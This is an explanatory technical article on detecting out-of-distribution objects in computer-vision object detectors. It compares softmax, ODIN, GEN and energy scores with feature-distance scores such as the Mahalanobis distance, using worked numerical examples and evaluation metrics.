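# Detecting out-of-distribution objects: distance scores over learned features compared with softmax and energy scores

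## Why do object detectors give known names to unfamiliar objects, and why does it matter?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds the objects in an image. For each one, it returns a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), a class name such as "car" or "dog", and a score between 0 and 1. Engineers train a detector on images in which people have already drawn the boxes and picked the names from a fixed list. PASCAL-VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, has 20 classes. COCO, a larger one, has 80, and the driving dataset BDD100K has 10. The world contains far more kinds of object, so a detector in use will encounter some that aren't on its list. It often puts a box around the unfamiliar object and gives it a known name with a high score.

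Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to catch these cases. An object is in-distribution (ID), or known, if its class is on the training list, and OOD, or unknown, if it is not. Methods usually compute an OOD score for every box and flag the box as unknown when the score crosses a threshold. Some scores use the detector's class outputs, while others measure how far the network's internal description of the object lies from its descriptions of training objects.

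### From image to list

A detector typically starts with hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes per image, far more than there are objects. For each candidate, the network computes a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents that part of the image. A final layer turns the vector into logits, one raw score per class. Many detectors then apply the softmax function, which turns logits z into probabilities p that add up to one: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Others map each logit separately to a number between 0 and 1, so the class scores need not add up to one.

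Two filters reduce the number of candidates. The first, a confidence threshold, discards every candidate whose best class score is too low. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), developers usually choose the threshold that gives the highest mean average precision (mAP) on test images of the known classes. mAP summarizes how many known objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right. Unknown objects don't affect the choice of threshold. The second filter, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, then repeats with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. Overlap means intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

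Faster R-CNN detects objects in two stages. In the first, a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies small learned filters across the image, produces a grid of features. A small "region proposal network" then runs over that grid and proposes boxes that probably contain an object of some kind. The second stage passes the features inside each proposed box through further layers, and outputs class scores and a corrected box. Each proposed box has its own feature vector just before the class outputs, so the vector is easy to locate. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) uses a version in which this vector is 2,048 numbers long.

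YOLO, a family of one-stage detectors, doesn't use region proposals. The network divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and class scores directly at every grid position. Recent versions use grids at three resolutions. An object's features are the values at the grid position that produced its box. Unlike Faster R-CNN, YOLO has no step that crops the object out, and users have to choose which layer to take the feature vector from.

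Detection transformers, such as Deformable DETR and RT-DETR, use a fixed set of queries, often 300. Each query is a vector that several layers update using the image features and the other queries, until it represents one object or nothing. Two small output layers then compute the class scores and the box from the final vector, which is the object's feature vector and commonly has 256 numbers. Training matches each labelled object to exactly one query, which discourages duplicate detections, so these detectors usually run without non-maximum suppression.

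### No box to tick for "something else"

None of these designs has an output that means "an object, but not one on the list". A plain softmax assigns probabilities only to the listed classes, and these must add up to one, so the listed classes receive all the probability even when the object is an unlisted one, such as an elephant. A threshold can reject a prediction whose highest probability is low, but Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that thresholded softmax cannot, by construction, return "none of the known classes" as an answer.

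Detectors have to learn to reject things, since most of any image is background such as sky, road and wall. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, sort detectors by how they do this and find a weakness in each approach.

Faster R-CNN has an extra "background" class, which engineers train on regions without a labelled object. No dataset can include every kind of unlisted object, so the network learns to reject the background it was trained on but is not guaranteed to reject an unfamiliar object such as a wrench. These detectors also judge each object class's probability separately, because the background probability often exceeds that of the correct class even for known objects. They can therefore label a region "cow" even when "background" has a higher probability.

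RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so in principle it can reject them all. But training only determines the boundary between "cow" and the other things in the training examples. Beyond those examples, the "cow" region extends without limit, so an unfamiliar object can fall deep inside it and be labeled a cow. This is called unbounded open-space risk.

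Early YOLO versions added an "objectness" score, which their designers meant as the probability that a known object is present. Dhamija and colleagues found it high for many unknown objects too, and suggest reading it as a score for objects in general. (YOLOv8, a later version, no longer has a separate objectness output.)

The paper's opening illustration uses detectors trained on the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes and images containing elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, none of which belong to those classes. Faster R-CNN returned "cow" with 0.96 confidence and "horse" with 0.93, and RetinaNet returned "cow" with 0.77. A confidence threshold high enough to remove the two Faster R-CNN errors would also remove many real cows.

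### The wrong name and the missing box

A detector can fail on an unknown object by giving it a known label or by missing it, and the two failures need different fixes. Suppose a car's detector is trained to recognize the ten BDD100K classes, which include pedestrian, rider, car and truck. If a loose horse is standing in the lane, the detector might label it "rider" with a score of 0.8. The planning software would then predict that it will move steadily along the lane like a cyclist, which is not how horses move. If a mattress has fallen off a van, there might be no candidate box over it that clears the confidence threshold, and the planning software would treat the road as empty.

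An OOD score needs a box to work on, so it can help with the horse but not with the mattress. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (Inkawhich, 2024) observes that a two-stage detector can lose an object before classification, because the classifier never receives objects that the proposal network doesn't confidently propose. Ordinary training encourages this by treating unboxed objects as background, including the many in photographs that fall outside the listed classes.

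Researchers disagree about whether a detector makes an error when it draws no box around an unfamiliar object, and the answer depends on the application. Dhamija and colleagues describe a detector's task as finding the listed objects and ignoring everything else, so drawing no box around an unlisted elephant is correct. That is surely right for software that counts cattle in aerial photographs. Montoya and colleagues have safety-critical uses in mind, and argue that missing an unknown object can be as hazardous as misnaming it. A car, for example, has to avoid a mattress even if mattresses aren't on the detector's list.

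A wrong name matters because other software acts on it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) want a detected OOD input to trigger a safe fallback mode. They say softmax hides the need for one because it can assign high confidence to OOD inputs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give handing control to a human driver as one such fallback. They also describe a medical diagnosis system that meets a disease missing from its training data and names a familiar one instead.

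### The first open-set tests

Standard benchmarks did not expose the problem because their training and test images shared the same class list. "Open-set" tests add objects from outside the list. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) ran an early one in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, using SSD, a one-stage detector with a background class, which they fine-tuned on COCO. Their main test set was 30,000 computer-rendered indoor images, 30 from each of 1,000 scenes. The scenes held 182 kinds of object, 100 of which were missing from COCO. The team counted open-set errors, which are detections that give an unknown object a known name. Plain SSD made 18,331 of them. It was a weak detector on these images overall, with a recall (the share of known objects it found) of 16.5% and a precision (the share of its detections that were right) of 32.8%.

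They tested a remedy based on entropy, H = −Σ q_i log q_i, where q_i is the probability of class i. Entropy is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly across the classes. Rejecting high-entropy detections from plain SSD cut the errors to 12,638 and lowered recall by half a point. Their own method, dropout sampling, runs the same image through the network up to 42 times, with a random part of the network switched off each time. It groups the boxes that nearly coincide, averages their softmax outputs and takes the entropy of the average. If the runs favor different classes for an object, its entropy goes up.

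How well dropout sampling worked depended on the entropy threshold. With ten passes and the same F1 score as plain SSD (F1 combines precision and recall), it made 8,225 open-set errors, less than half as many as plain SSD. At its most accurate setting, which used 42 passes, recall rose to 27.8%, but errors rose to 32,034, about 75% more than plain SSD. Some of that increase may be due to how errors were counted, because the grouping rule was strict enough that one object could yield several detections, and each wrong one counted. The method is also slow. At 0.05 seconds per pass, 42 passes take about two seconds per image.

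Miller and colleagues also tested on 75 real images from a robot driving around their campus, and checked the results by eye. In one image, plain SSD labelled a drinks shelf "refrigerator" four times. The entropy test on plain SSD rejected the correct detections of a person but kept two of the refrigerators, while dropout sampling kept a person and none of the refrigerators. One image proves little, but it shows that a detector can be more confident in a wrong label than in a right one, which is a problem for every later score.

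Dhamija and colleagues then gave the problem a formal definition, a test protocol and a metric, and compared Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv2. Their protocol has the detectors train on PASCAL-VOC and run on a mixture of VOC and COCO images, according to *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022), which built larger mixtures of the same kind, with up to four COCO images for every VOC image. The metric, Wilderness Impact, compares precision with and without unknown objects in the test:

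Wilderness Impact = (precision on known objects only ÷ precision on known and unknown objects together) − 1

A score of zero is ideal because it means that unknown objects caused no false detections. In *Towards Open World Object Detection*, which adopted the metric, Faster R-CNN trained on the VOC classes scored 0.070 at a recall of 0.8. If its precision had been 80% on known objects alone, that score would mean a drop to about 75% once unknown objects were included. The detector mistook 13,396 unknown objects for known ones. A reference detector that also had labels for the unknown classes still made 7,080 such mistakes, so roughly half remained even with those labels.

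The same work also measured how unknown objects affect mAP. Faster R-CNN reached 81.86% on VOC images alone and 77.09% when an equal number of COCO images of unknown objects were mixed in. The drop is under five points partly because mAP still counts all the known objects the detector finds, and a false "cow" on an elephant counts the same as a false "cow" on a patch of grass. The dropout method of Miller and colleagues fell further, from 78.15% to 71.07%.

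### New objects and bad views

A detector can give a confident wrong label both to an object that isn't on its list of known classes, such as a horse in the lane, and to an ordinary car in thick fog, at night or through a dirty lens. The shared symptom makes the two cases easy to confuse. Dhamija and colleagues call the second kind "unknown knowns", meaning novel views of objects on the list. They show a known object misclassified in snow or rain, with "bottle" scores as high as 0.95.

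The detector should still label the foggy car as a car, perhaps with less confidence, but it should not give the horse any label on its list. Flagging both as "unknown" would be cautious, but the detector would then fail to recognize real cars in bad weather.

Researchers use the term OOD inconsistently. Nitsch and colleagues apply it to any input that the training data represents poorly, which would include the fog. Lu and colleagues reserve it for unseen categories and assign perceptual oddities to the neighbouring field of anomaly detection. The object-detection benchmarks mostly use the narrower sense, as do the definitions given at the start, so good benchmark results provide little evidence about how a detector handles fog.

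### Scoring the scores

An OOD score assigns one number to each detected box. By convention, a higher number means a more familiar object. Larger distances mean less familiar objects, so distance scores use the negative of the distance. The system accepts a detection as known if its score is at or above a threshold and flags it as unknown otherwise. This threshold is separate from the earlier confidence threshold, which is used to decide whether to output a box at all. Choosing the OOD threshold for a working system is a separate problem, and researchers mostly compare scores using two metrics that don't require setting a threshold by hand.

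Here are ten invented detections from a driving scene, sorted by an invented OOD score.

| Detector's label | What it really is | Known or OOD | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | car | known | 0.97 |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | known | 0.94 |
| rider | horse | OOD | 0.91 |
| car | car | known | 0.88 |
| bus | bus | known | 0.83 |
| truck | truck | known | 0.76 |
| pedestrian | wheelie bin | OOD | 0.70 |
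| bicycle | bicycle | known | 0.62 |
| bicycle | shopping trolley | OOD | 0.45 |
| car | hay bale | OOD | 0.30 |

Known objects are the positive class. A true positive is a known detection that the system accepts as known, and a false positive is an OOD detection that it accepts as known. Lowering the threshold from the top of the table to the bottom raises the true positive rate and the false positive rate from 0 to 100%. Plotting the first rate against the second gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it.

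That area is the probability that a randomly chosen known detection scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD detection. We can calculate it by counting pairs. The table has six known and four OOD detections, which make 24 pairs. Two known detections outscore the horse, five outscore the wheelie bin, and all six outscore the trolley and the hay bale. So 19 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 79%. A random score would get about 50%, and a perfect one 100%.

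FPR95 is the share of OOD detections that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known detections, so lower is better. With only six known detections, reaching 95% means accepting all six, so the threshold has to drop to the bicycle's score of 0.62. At that threshold, the system also accepts two of the four OOD detections, the horse and the wheelie bin, which gives an FPR95 of 50%.

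The same change can affect AUROC and FPR95 quite differently. Suppose the bicycle had scored 0.40 instead of 0.62. AUROC would fall from 79% to 75%, because one more pair would be in the wrong order. FPR95 would rise from 50% to 75%, because the threshold would have to be low enough to accept the trolley as a known object. FPR95 depends heavily on the known objects that look least familiar, so a few odd ones can raise it sharply.

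FPR95 also depends on which class is treated as positive. If OOD objects were the positive class, the 95% rule would require catching all four of them, including the horse, so the threshold would have to be just above 0.91. Four of the six known objects would then be false alarms, and the same table would give an FPR95 of 67%. AUROC would stay at 79% if the direction of the score were also reversed.

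The table has no row for the mattress, so both figures would be the same whether a detector missed one such object or fifty. Montoya and colleagues set out to measure what these figures leave out.

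## How do softmax and energy scores flag an unfamiliar object?

A detector has already computed a logit for every class by the time it draws a box. The OOD scores that require the least computation are simple functions of those logits, and engineers can add them to a trained detector without retraining it. Most need only the one forward pass (one run of the image through the network) that the detector already makes, whereas dropout sampling needed up to 42 passes.

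These output-based scores all rely on an unfamiliar object producing weaker or less decisive class outputs than a familiar one. It often does, but when it doesn't, the cause may be the formula, the network or the training loss.

### The highest probability

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the class that the detector picks:

MSP = max_i exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the softmax score for image classifiers in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They warned that it is misleading as a measure of confidence when viewed on its own. But to detect OOD objects, it only has to rank familiar objects above unfamiliar ones. A horse that scores 0.93 as "rider" can still be flagged if real riders nearly always score 0.99, because a threshold between the two scores will separate them.

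However, OOD inputs often score as high as known ones. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) cites a classifier of handwritten digits that gave random noise a class probability of 91%. The paper's explanation is that a softmax probability is conditional on the input belonging to one of the listed classes. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the object in the box belongs to any listed class, and a 9% chance that it is a rider. The conditional probability of "rider" is then 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9. The output does not include the 10%, which is the number an OOD detector needs.

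### ODIN and GEN

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", changes MSP in two ways. The first is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

ODIN = max_i exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

With T = 1, this is MSP. Hsu and colleagues use T = 1,000 because the original ODIN paper found little further gain from higher values.

Dividing the logits by 1,000 makes the probabilities nearly equal, but only the order of the detections matters, and the division changes that order in a useful way. For K classes and a large T, the score is approximately 1/K + (z_max − z_mean)/(K·T), where z_max is the largest logit and z_mean is the average one. ODIN therefore ranks detections by how far the top logit exceeds the average, while MSP depends mostly on its lead over the runner-up. For example, MSP is higher for the logits (10, 2, 1) than for (9,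 2, −5), at 0.9995 against 0.9991, while ODIN is higher for the second set, at 0.3357 against 0.3352. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) credits ODIN's success to this move from probabilities back towards logits, and adds that it led other researchers to use the largest logit itself as a score.

ODIN's second change is a small adjustment to the image. The method computes the score, finds whether increasing or decreasing each pixel would raise it, shifts every pixel slightly in that direction, and runs the network again. This tends to raise the scores of known images more than those of OOD images, which widens the gap between them. The full method requires two forward passes and one backward pass (the calculation that traces the score back to the pixels). It also needs a step size, which was originally chosen using examples of OOD data. Hsu and colleagues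 objected that a value tuned on one kind of OOD data might not suit another, so they chose it using only known images.

On detectors, ODIN usually means temperature scaling alone, which needs one forward pass. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) set ODIN's pixel adjustment to zero for Faster R-CNN because the region-cropping step makes the network not differentiable end to end.

GEN, or generalized entropy, uses the other class probabilities as well as the highest:

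G = Σ_i p_i^γ · (1 − p_i)^γ

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, typically 0.1. G is large when the probabilities are spread out, so the OOD score is −G. With many classes, the sum can be limited to the most probable ones. GEN also needs one forward pass.

The small exponent makes G sensitive to slight departures from certainty. Between a detection with probabilities of about (0.9995, 0.0003, 0.0001) and one with (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), ordinary entropy rises from 0.4% to 6% of its maximum, while G rises from 51% to 70% of its own. Neither formula adds information to the probabilities, but GEN can order two detections differently from entropy because it gives much more weight to the small probabilities when it sums over the classes. A difference in scale alone would not change the order.

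### What softmax discards

Suppose one detection has the logits (10, 2, 1) and another has (4, −4, −5), which are the same numbers with 6 subtracted from each. Subtracting 6 multiplies each exponential by exp(−6), and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the sum. Both detections therefore have the same class probabilities.

The energy score keeps the difference. It is the log of the sum that softmax divides by:

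energy score = log Σ_j exp(z_j)

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines energy as E = −log Σ_j exp(z_j), so familiar inputs have low energy.

| Score | Logits (10, 2, 1) | Logits (4, −4, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| ODIN, T = 1,000, no pixel adjustment | 0.3352 | 0.3352 |
| GEN (−G), γ = 0.1 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| Largest logit | 10 | 4 |
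| Energy score | 10.0005 | 4.0005 |

Temperature scaling doesn't separate the two inputs, because subtracting 6 from every logit leaves the gap between the top logit and the average unchanged. GEN can't separate them either, because it uses only the softmax probabilities, which are the same for both inputs.

MSP and the energy score are closely related. Taking the log of the MSP formula gives

log MSP = z_max − energy score

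For known objects, the largest logit and the energy score both tend to be high. MSP depends only on the difference between them, so much of the information that distinguishes known objects cancels out. Liu and colleagues show this with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number from another dataset had nearly the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

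Liu and colleagues offer a probabilistic explanation for why known objects should have higher energy scores. If the density of the training data were proportional to exp(−E(x)), ranking inputs by energy score would be the same as ranking them by how common they are in that data. They also argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of training examples. Each step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and the log of the sum of exponentials depends mostly on the largest logit.

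Standard training only weakly supports the density interpretation of energy. The usual loss is −log of the probability of the correct class. Adding 6 to every logit leaves that probability unchanged but raises the energy score by 6, so two networks could have identical losses on every image and very different energy scores. Training tends to produce higher energy scores on familiar objects, but the loss doesn't require it, so the evidence for using energy has to come from experiments.

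Energy can also do worse than MSP. Suppose a tractor, which isn't on the list, looks half like a car and half like a truck and gets the logits (6, 6, 0). A distant but real car gets (5, −3, −4). MSP separates them well, scoring the tractor 0.50 and the car 0.9995. The energy scores are 6.7 and 5.0, so the tractor looks more familiar than the car. Energy measures the total evidence across classes, so an unfamiliar object with strong evidence for two classes can score as familiar.

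In experiments by Liu and colleagues on six OOD datasets, replacing MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 of the CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets (textures and house numbers). They also tried temperatures up to 1,000 for energy and found that higher ones made it worse. This is expected, because at a high temperature the energy score, apart from a constant, approaches the average logit, which is a poor measure of whether any one class fits well. Energy therefore works with T = 1 and needs no tuning.

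More recent tests on image classifiers produced similar results. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, trained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet and measured an average FPR95 of 64.8% for MSP, 56.5% for ODIN and 57.5% for energy. ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy, reached 30.8%, so much of energy's weakness in that test apparently came from a few extreme features and not from the formula. These tests used networks that classify whole images, so they don't cover the problems raised by a detector's boxes and background regions.

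### High confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type, become more confident as inputs become less like anything in the training data.

The units of a ReLU network output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Because the number of regions is finite, a straight line outward from the origin eventually enters one that it never leaves. Beyond that point, each logit changes at a constant rate along the line. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one logit's lead over the others keeps growing and its softmax probability approaches 1.

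Suppose there are only two classes, and that in the outermost region the logit for "car" rises by 0.3 per unit of distance and the logit for "truck" by 0.1. Ignoring their starting values, the gap after 10 units is 2, and the probability of "car" is 0.88. After 100 units the gap is 20, and the probability is within about two parts in a billion of 1. A temperature of 1,000 only delays this, since the probability reaches the same value after 100,000 units. ODIN's pixel adjustment doesn't help either, as Hein and colleagues note, because it moves the input toward higher confidence.

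They conclude that no technique that operates on the classifier's output can identify these inputs as OOD. For energy, this depends on how the logits change. In the example, the energy score after 100 units is about 30, so the input looks extremely familiar. But if every logit were falling, with "car" falling more slowly than "truck", the energy score would drop without limit while MSP still approached 1, so energy would flag the input and MSP would not. Ordinary training does not determine which case occurs.

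The theorem concerns inputs that can move infinitely far from the training data, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues say the result doesn't directly apply to images, although they could use the same idea to construct images with high-confidence predictions. A horse on a road is also a fairly ordinary image, and not far from the training photographs in this sense. So the theorem doesn't explain every confident mistake, but it does rule out a general guarantee that confidence will fall when an object is strange enough.

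Hein and colleagues also proved a contrasting result for radial basis function networks, which compute their class outputs from an input's distances to the training points. Far from all of those points, the outputs shrink towards zero, so the softmax probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K. Softmax alone therefore does not cause high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, because it gives sensible probabilities when its inputs depend on distance in this way.

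### Calibration on unfamiliar images

A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the boxes it labels "pedestrian" with probability 0.8 contain pedestrians. Calibration on known objects doesn't guarantee anything about unknown ones. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024) examined Faster R-CNN and DETR, the original detection transformer, on known and unknown objects. They used detectors already trained on COCO and, as OOD data, OpenImages photographs that contained none of the 80 COCO classes.

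The detectors assigned high probability to "background" on the unfamiliar objects, where the researchers had hoped to see high entropy, and were even more overconfident than on familiar images. They give the example of a flock of sheep in front of an autonomous vehicle whose detector wasn't trained to recognize sheep. The outputs would look the same as those for an empty road.

This seems to conflict with the elephant that Faster R-CNN labelled "cow" with 0.96 confidence, but the results probably concern different predictions. DETR makes 100 predictions per image and Faster R-CNN makes 1,000 before filtering. Nearly all of these can be confidently labelled "background" while one or two are confidently labelled "cow". OOD scores then apply only to boxes that pass the confidence threshold. This sample is biased because the threshold removes the low-confidence predictions that MSP or entropy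 would have flagged.

Filtering changes calibration on known objects too. Huseljic and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of Faster R-CNN and DETR on two COCO classes, giraffe and elephant. Faster R-CNN's probabilities for the two animals were too low before filtering and too high after the confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression were applied. Its calibration error, averaged over all class probabilities, was 0.077 without filtering and 0.140 with it. DETR, which doesn't need filtering, had an error of 0.053.

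A third experiment tested familiar classes in unfamiliar pictures. It used detectors fine-tuned on ten traffic classes and replaced the COCO test images with OpenImages photographs of the same classes. DETR's probabilities became less reliable, with its calibration error rising from 0.059 to 0.099. But the distribution of entropy values hardly changed, so the probabilities looked about as certain as before.

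### One softmax or many sigmoids

The formulas so far assume a softmax over only the known classes, which few detectors use. Faster R-CNN adds a background class to the softmax, and DETR adds a "no object" class. RetinaNet, recent YOLO versions, and most detection transformers after DETR, including Deformable DETR and RT-DETR, use a separate sigmoid for each class: σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If a detector has a background class, its energy and MSP scores depend on whether that class is included. Suppose a box has logits of 2 for car, 1 for truck and 6 for background. With background included, the energy score is 6.0, which marks the box as very familiar even though the network has found almost no evidence of a known object. Over the object classes alone, the score is 2.3. Similarly, the softmax probability of "car" is 0.02 with background in the denominator and 0.73 without it. When Du and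 colleagues define energy for a detector, they sum over only the object classes. A paper that reports "MSP" or "energy" for Faster R-CNN without saying whether background is included omits a detail that can change the result.

With sigmoid outputs, MSP becomes the highest class probability, max_i σ(z_i), even though there is no longer a softmax. The sigmoid increases with its logit, so this score ranks detections in the same order as the largest logit. Unlike softmax, it doesn't cancel a shift common to all the logits, so the example pair no longer ties. σ(10) is 0.99995 and σ(4) is 0.982.

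A sigmoid detector makes a yes-or-no decision for every class, and its training loss pushes each logit above zero for "yes" and below zero for "no". Adding 6 to every logit would turn many correct "no" decisions into wrong ones and raise the loss sharply. The loss therefore constrains the absolute level of the logits, which the loss for a plain softmax does not do.

But many of these detectors also compare MSP with their confidence threshold. Suppose the detector outputs boxes with an MSP above 0.3, and an engineer flags every box below 0.6 as unknown. This relabels all detections between 0.3 and 0.6 as "unknown". Some will be unfamiliar objects and others will be real cars that are small, distant or half hidden, and the score can't be used to distinguish them.

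The simpler of the two ways to apply the energy score to a sigmoid detector is to keep the formula log Σ_j exp(z_j) and use the sigmoid logits. The result is still usable, but it is no longer the log of a softmax denominator, because the detector doesn't compute one. It also tends to add little to MSP. If the top logit is 1 and the other 79 COCO classes each have a logit of −5, the energy score is 1.18, very close to the top logit. The two scores differ much only when several classes have high logits at once.

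The other way starts from the fact that a sigmoid is a softmax over two options, one with logit z and the other with logit 0. The energy score for that pair is log(1 + exp(z)), and adding it up over the classes gives what researchers call joint energy:

joint energy = Σ_i log(1 + exp(z_i))

This equals −log Π_i (1 − σ(z_i)). If we treat the yes-or-no decisions as independent, the product is the probability that the object belongs to none of the listed classes, so a high joint energy means that this probability is low. The joint energy is 13.4 for (10, 2, 1) and 4.0 for (4, −4, −5). The gap is larger because the second and third classes add 3.4 to the first total and almost nothing to the second. This isn't always an advantage, since the tractor that resembles both a car and a truck would again look familiar.

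The claim that energy beats softmax therefore applies to a particular kind of output layer. The main argument for it does not hold for a sigmoid detector, where comparing MSP with energy mostly means comparing the largest logit with a sum that the largest logit dominates.

### Training energy with artificial outliers

Post-hoc scores depend on whatever logits ordinary training produced. In his thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), Xuefeng Du blames overconfidence on training that minimizes errors on known data without accounting for anything else. The obvious remedy is to train the network on some unknown data too. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifier with a large collection of web images, penalizing known images whose energy was too high and web images whose energy was too low. Average FPR95 fell from 33.0% to 3.3%. Suitable outliers are hard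 to get, however. They have to be varied, and someone has to remove every image that contains a known class, which is much harder for street scenes full of cars than for single-object pictures.

VOS, or virtual outlier synthesis, generates outliers instead of collecting them. These outliers are feature vectors, which have far fewer dimensions than images. Du and colleagues built VOS on Faster R-CNN.

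1. Train the detector normally for the first two-thirds of the schedule, which is 12,000 of 18,000 iterations on PASCAL-VOC. Earlier than this, the features don't separate the classes well enough for the next step.
2. Keep a running store of recent feature vectors for each class, 1,000 per class on PASCAL-VOC and 300 on BDD100K, where some classes have few objects. Compute the mean vector of each class and one covariance matrix for all classes together. The covariance describes how widely the features spread in each direction. A mean and a covariance define a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud around the typical member of the class.
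3. Draw 10,000 random vectors from each class's Gaussian and keep only the least likely one. It lies at the edge of the cloud, somewhere between "clearly a car" and "nothing like a car". This is a virtual outlier.
4. Pass the virtual outliers through the detector's final layer to get their logits, and compute an energy for them and for the real training objects. The energy formula has a learned weight for each class, E = −log Σ_k w_k·exp(z_k), because some classes are much more common than others.
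5. Feed each energy into a small two-layer network that outputs the probability that the object is known. A logistic loss trains it to give real objects a high probability and virtual outliers a low one. Du and colleagues add this loss, multiplied by 0.1, to the usual detection loss, so it also reshapes the detector itself.

In a tuning experiment that used noisy PASCAL-VOC images as OOD data, keeping only the least likely of the 10,000 vectors gave an AUROC of 83%, compared with 74% when the cutoff was the tenth least likely. More likely samples resemble real members of the class, so training the network to reject them presumably teaches it to reject some known objects.

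Du and colleagues also tried adding an extra class for the virtual outliers, the most direct way to supply the missing "something else" option. This did worse than the energy loss. They think the extra class makes classification harder, and mAP on known objects did fall slightly. The full method kept mAP about the same and, in their tests, let through fewer OOD detections than the plain energy score.

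At test time, VOS computes a detection's energy from its logits, feeds it to the small network and compares the resulting probability with a threshold. This takes one forward pass and no longer uses the Gaussians. VOS relies on distances between features during training, but its score is output-based, so two detections with the same energy get the same score even if only one has features close to those of the training objects.

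## How do distance scores use a detector's learned features?

A distance-based score can separate two detections with identical logits because their features can still differ. A final layer that turns 2,048 features into 21 logits (20 classes and background) leaves at least 2,027 independent directions in which the features can change without changing any logit. An unfamiliar object may differ from the training objects mainly in those directions, but this depends on the network, since ordinary training doesn't optimize features to set unknown objects apart.

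### Building the reference set

These scores are post-hoc methods, and most follow the same steps:

1. Run the trained detector over its training images and keep the boxes that pass the usual filters.
2. Store the feature vector and predicted class of each box.
3. Either summarize the vectors, for example with a mean for each class, or keep them all.
4. For each new detection, compute the distance from its feature vector to the summary or to the stored vectors.

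The boxes in step 1 are usually the detector's own rather than hand-drawn. Montoya and colleagues build their statistics this way. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) do the same in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, applying the same detection rule to the training images as at test time. A detector's boxes rarely fit exactly. They may cut off a wheel or include a strip of road, which affects the features. Statistics from hand-drawn boxes would describe better-framed objects than the detector finds in use, so ordinary detections could look unfamiliar.

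However, the detector's mistakes are included in the statistics. If it labels a statue "person" in a training image, the statue's features count towards the "person" class. One remedy is to leave out training examples that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) suggests this for image classifiers. In a detector, this filtering might also remove small and half-hidden known objects, so similar objects would look less familiar at test time.

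The training images are another source of error because the network has adapted to them, and its features may cluster more tightly there than on new images of the same classes. A threshold that accepts 95% of training detections could then accept fewer than 95% of new detections of known classes. Lee and colleagues compute class statistics from half of the training images and take reference scores from the other half. This avoids scoring a vector against statistics that include it, but the detector has trained on both halves. Images of known classes held out from training would be a safer source of reference scores.

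### Mahalanobis distance

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis score for image classifiers. For detectors, the method computes the mean feature vector μ_c of the N_c stored detections in each class c, and one covariance matrix S for all N detections:

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{j in c} z_j

S = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{j in c} (z_j − μ_c)(z_j − μ_c)ᵀ

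These are the same kinds of class mean and shared covariance that VOS uses to draw its virtual outliers. The score for a new vector z is

Mahalanobis score = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The expression after the minimum is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c. Squaring doesn't change the ranking. The minimum runs over every class, so the score doesn't use the label the detector gave the new object.

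Suppose a class has its mean at the origin and two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The distance divides each feature by its standard deviation, which is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

| Point | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 |

Of the two points, (0, 2) is more unusual, even though it is closer to the mean by ordinary distance, because known objects often differ from the mean by 3 in the first feature but almost never by 2 in the second. When features are correlated, multiplying by S⁻¹ has the same effect along rotated axes.

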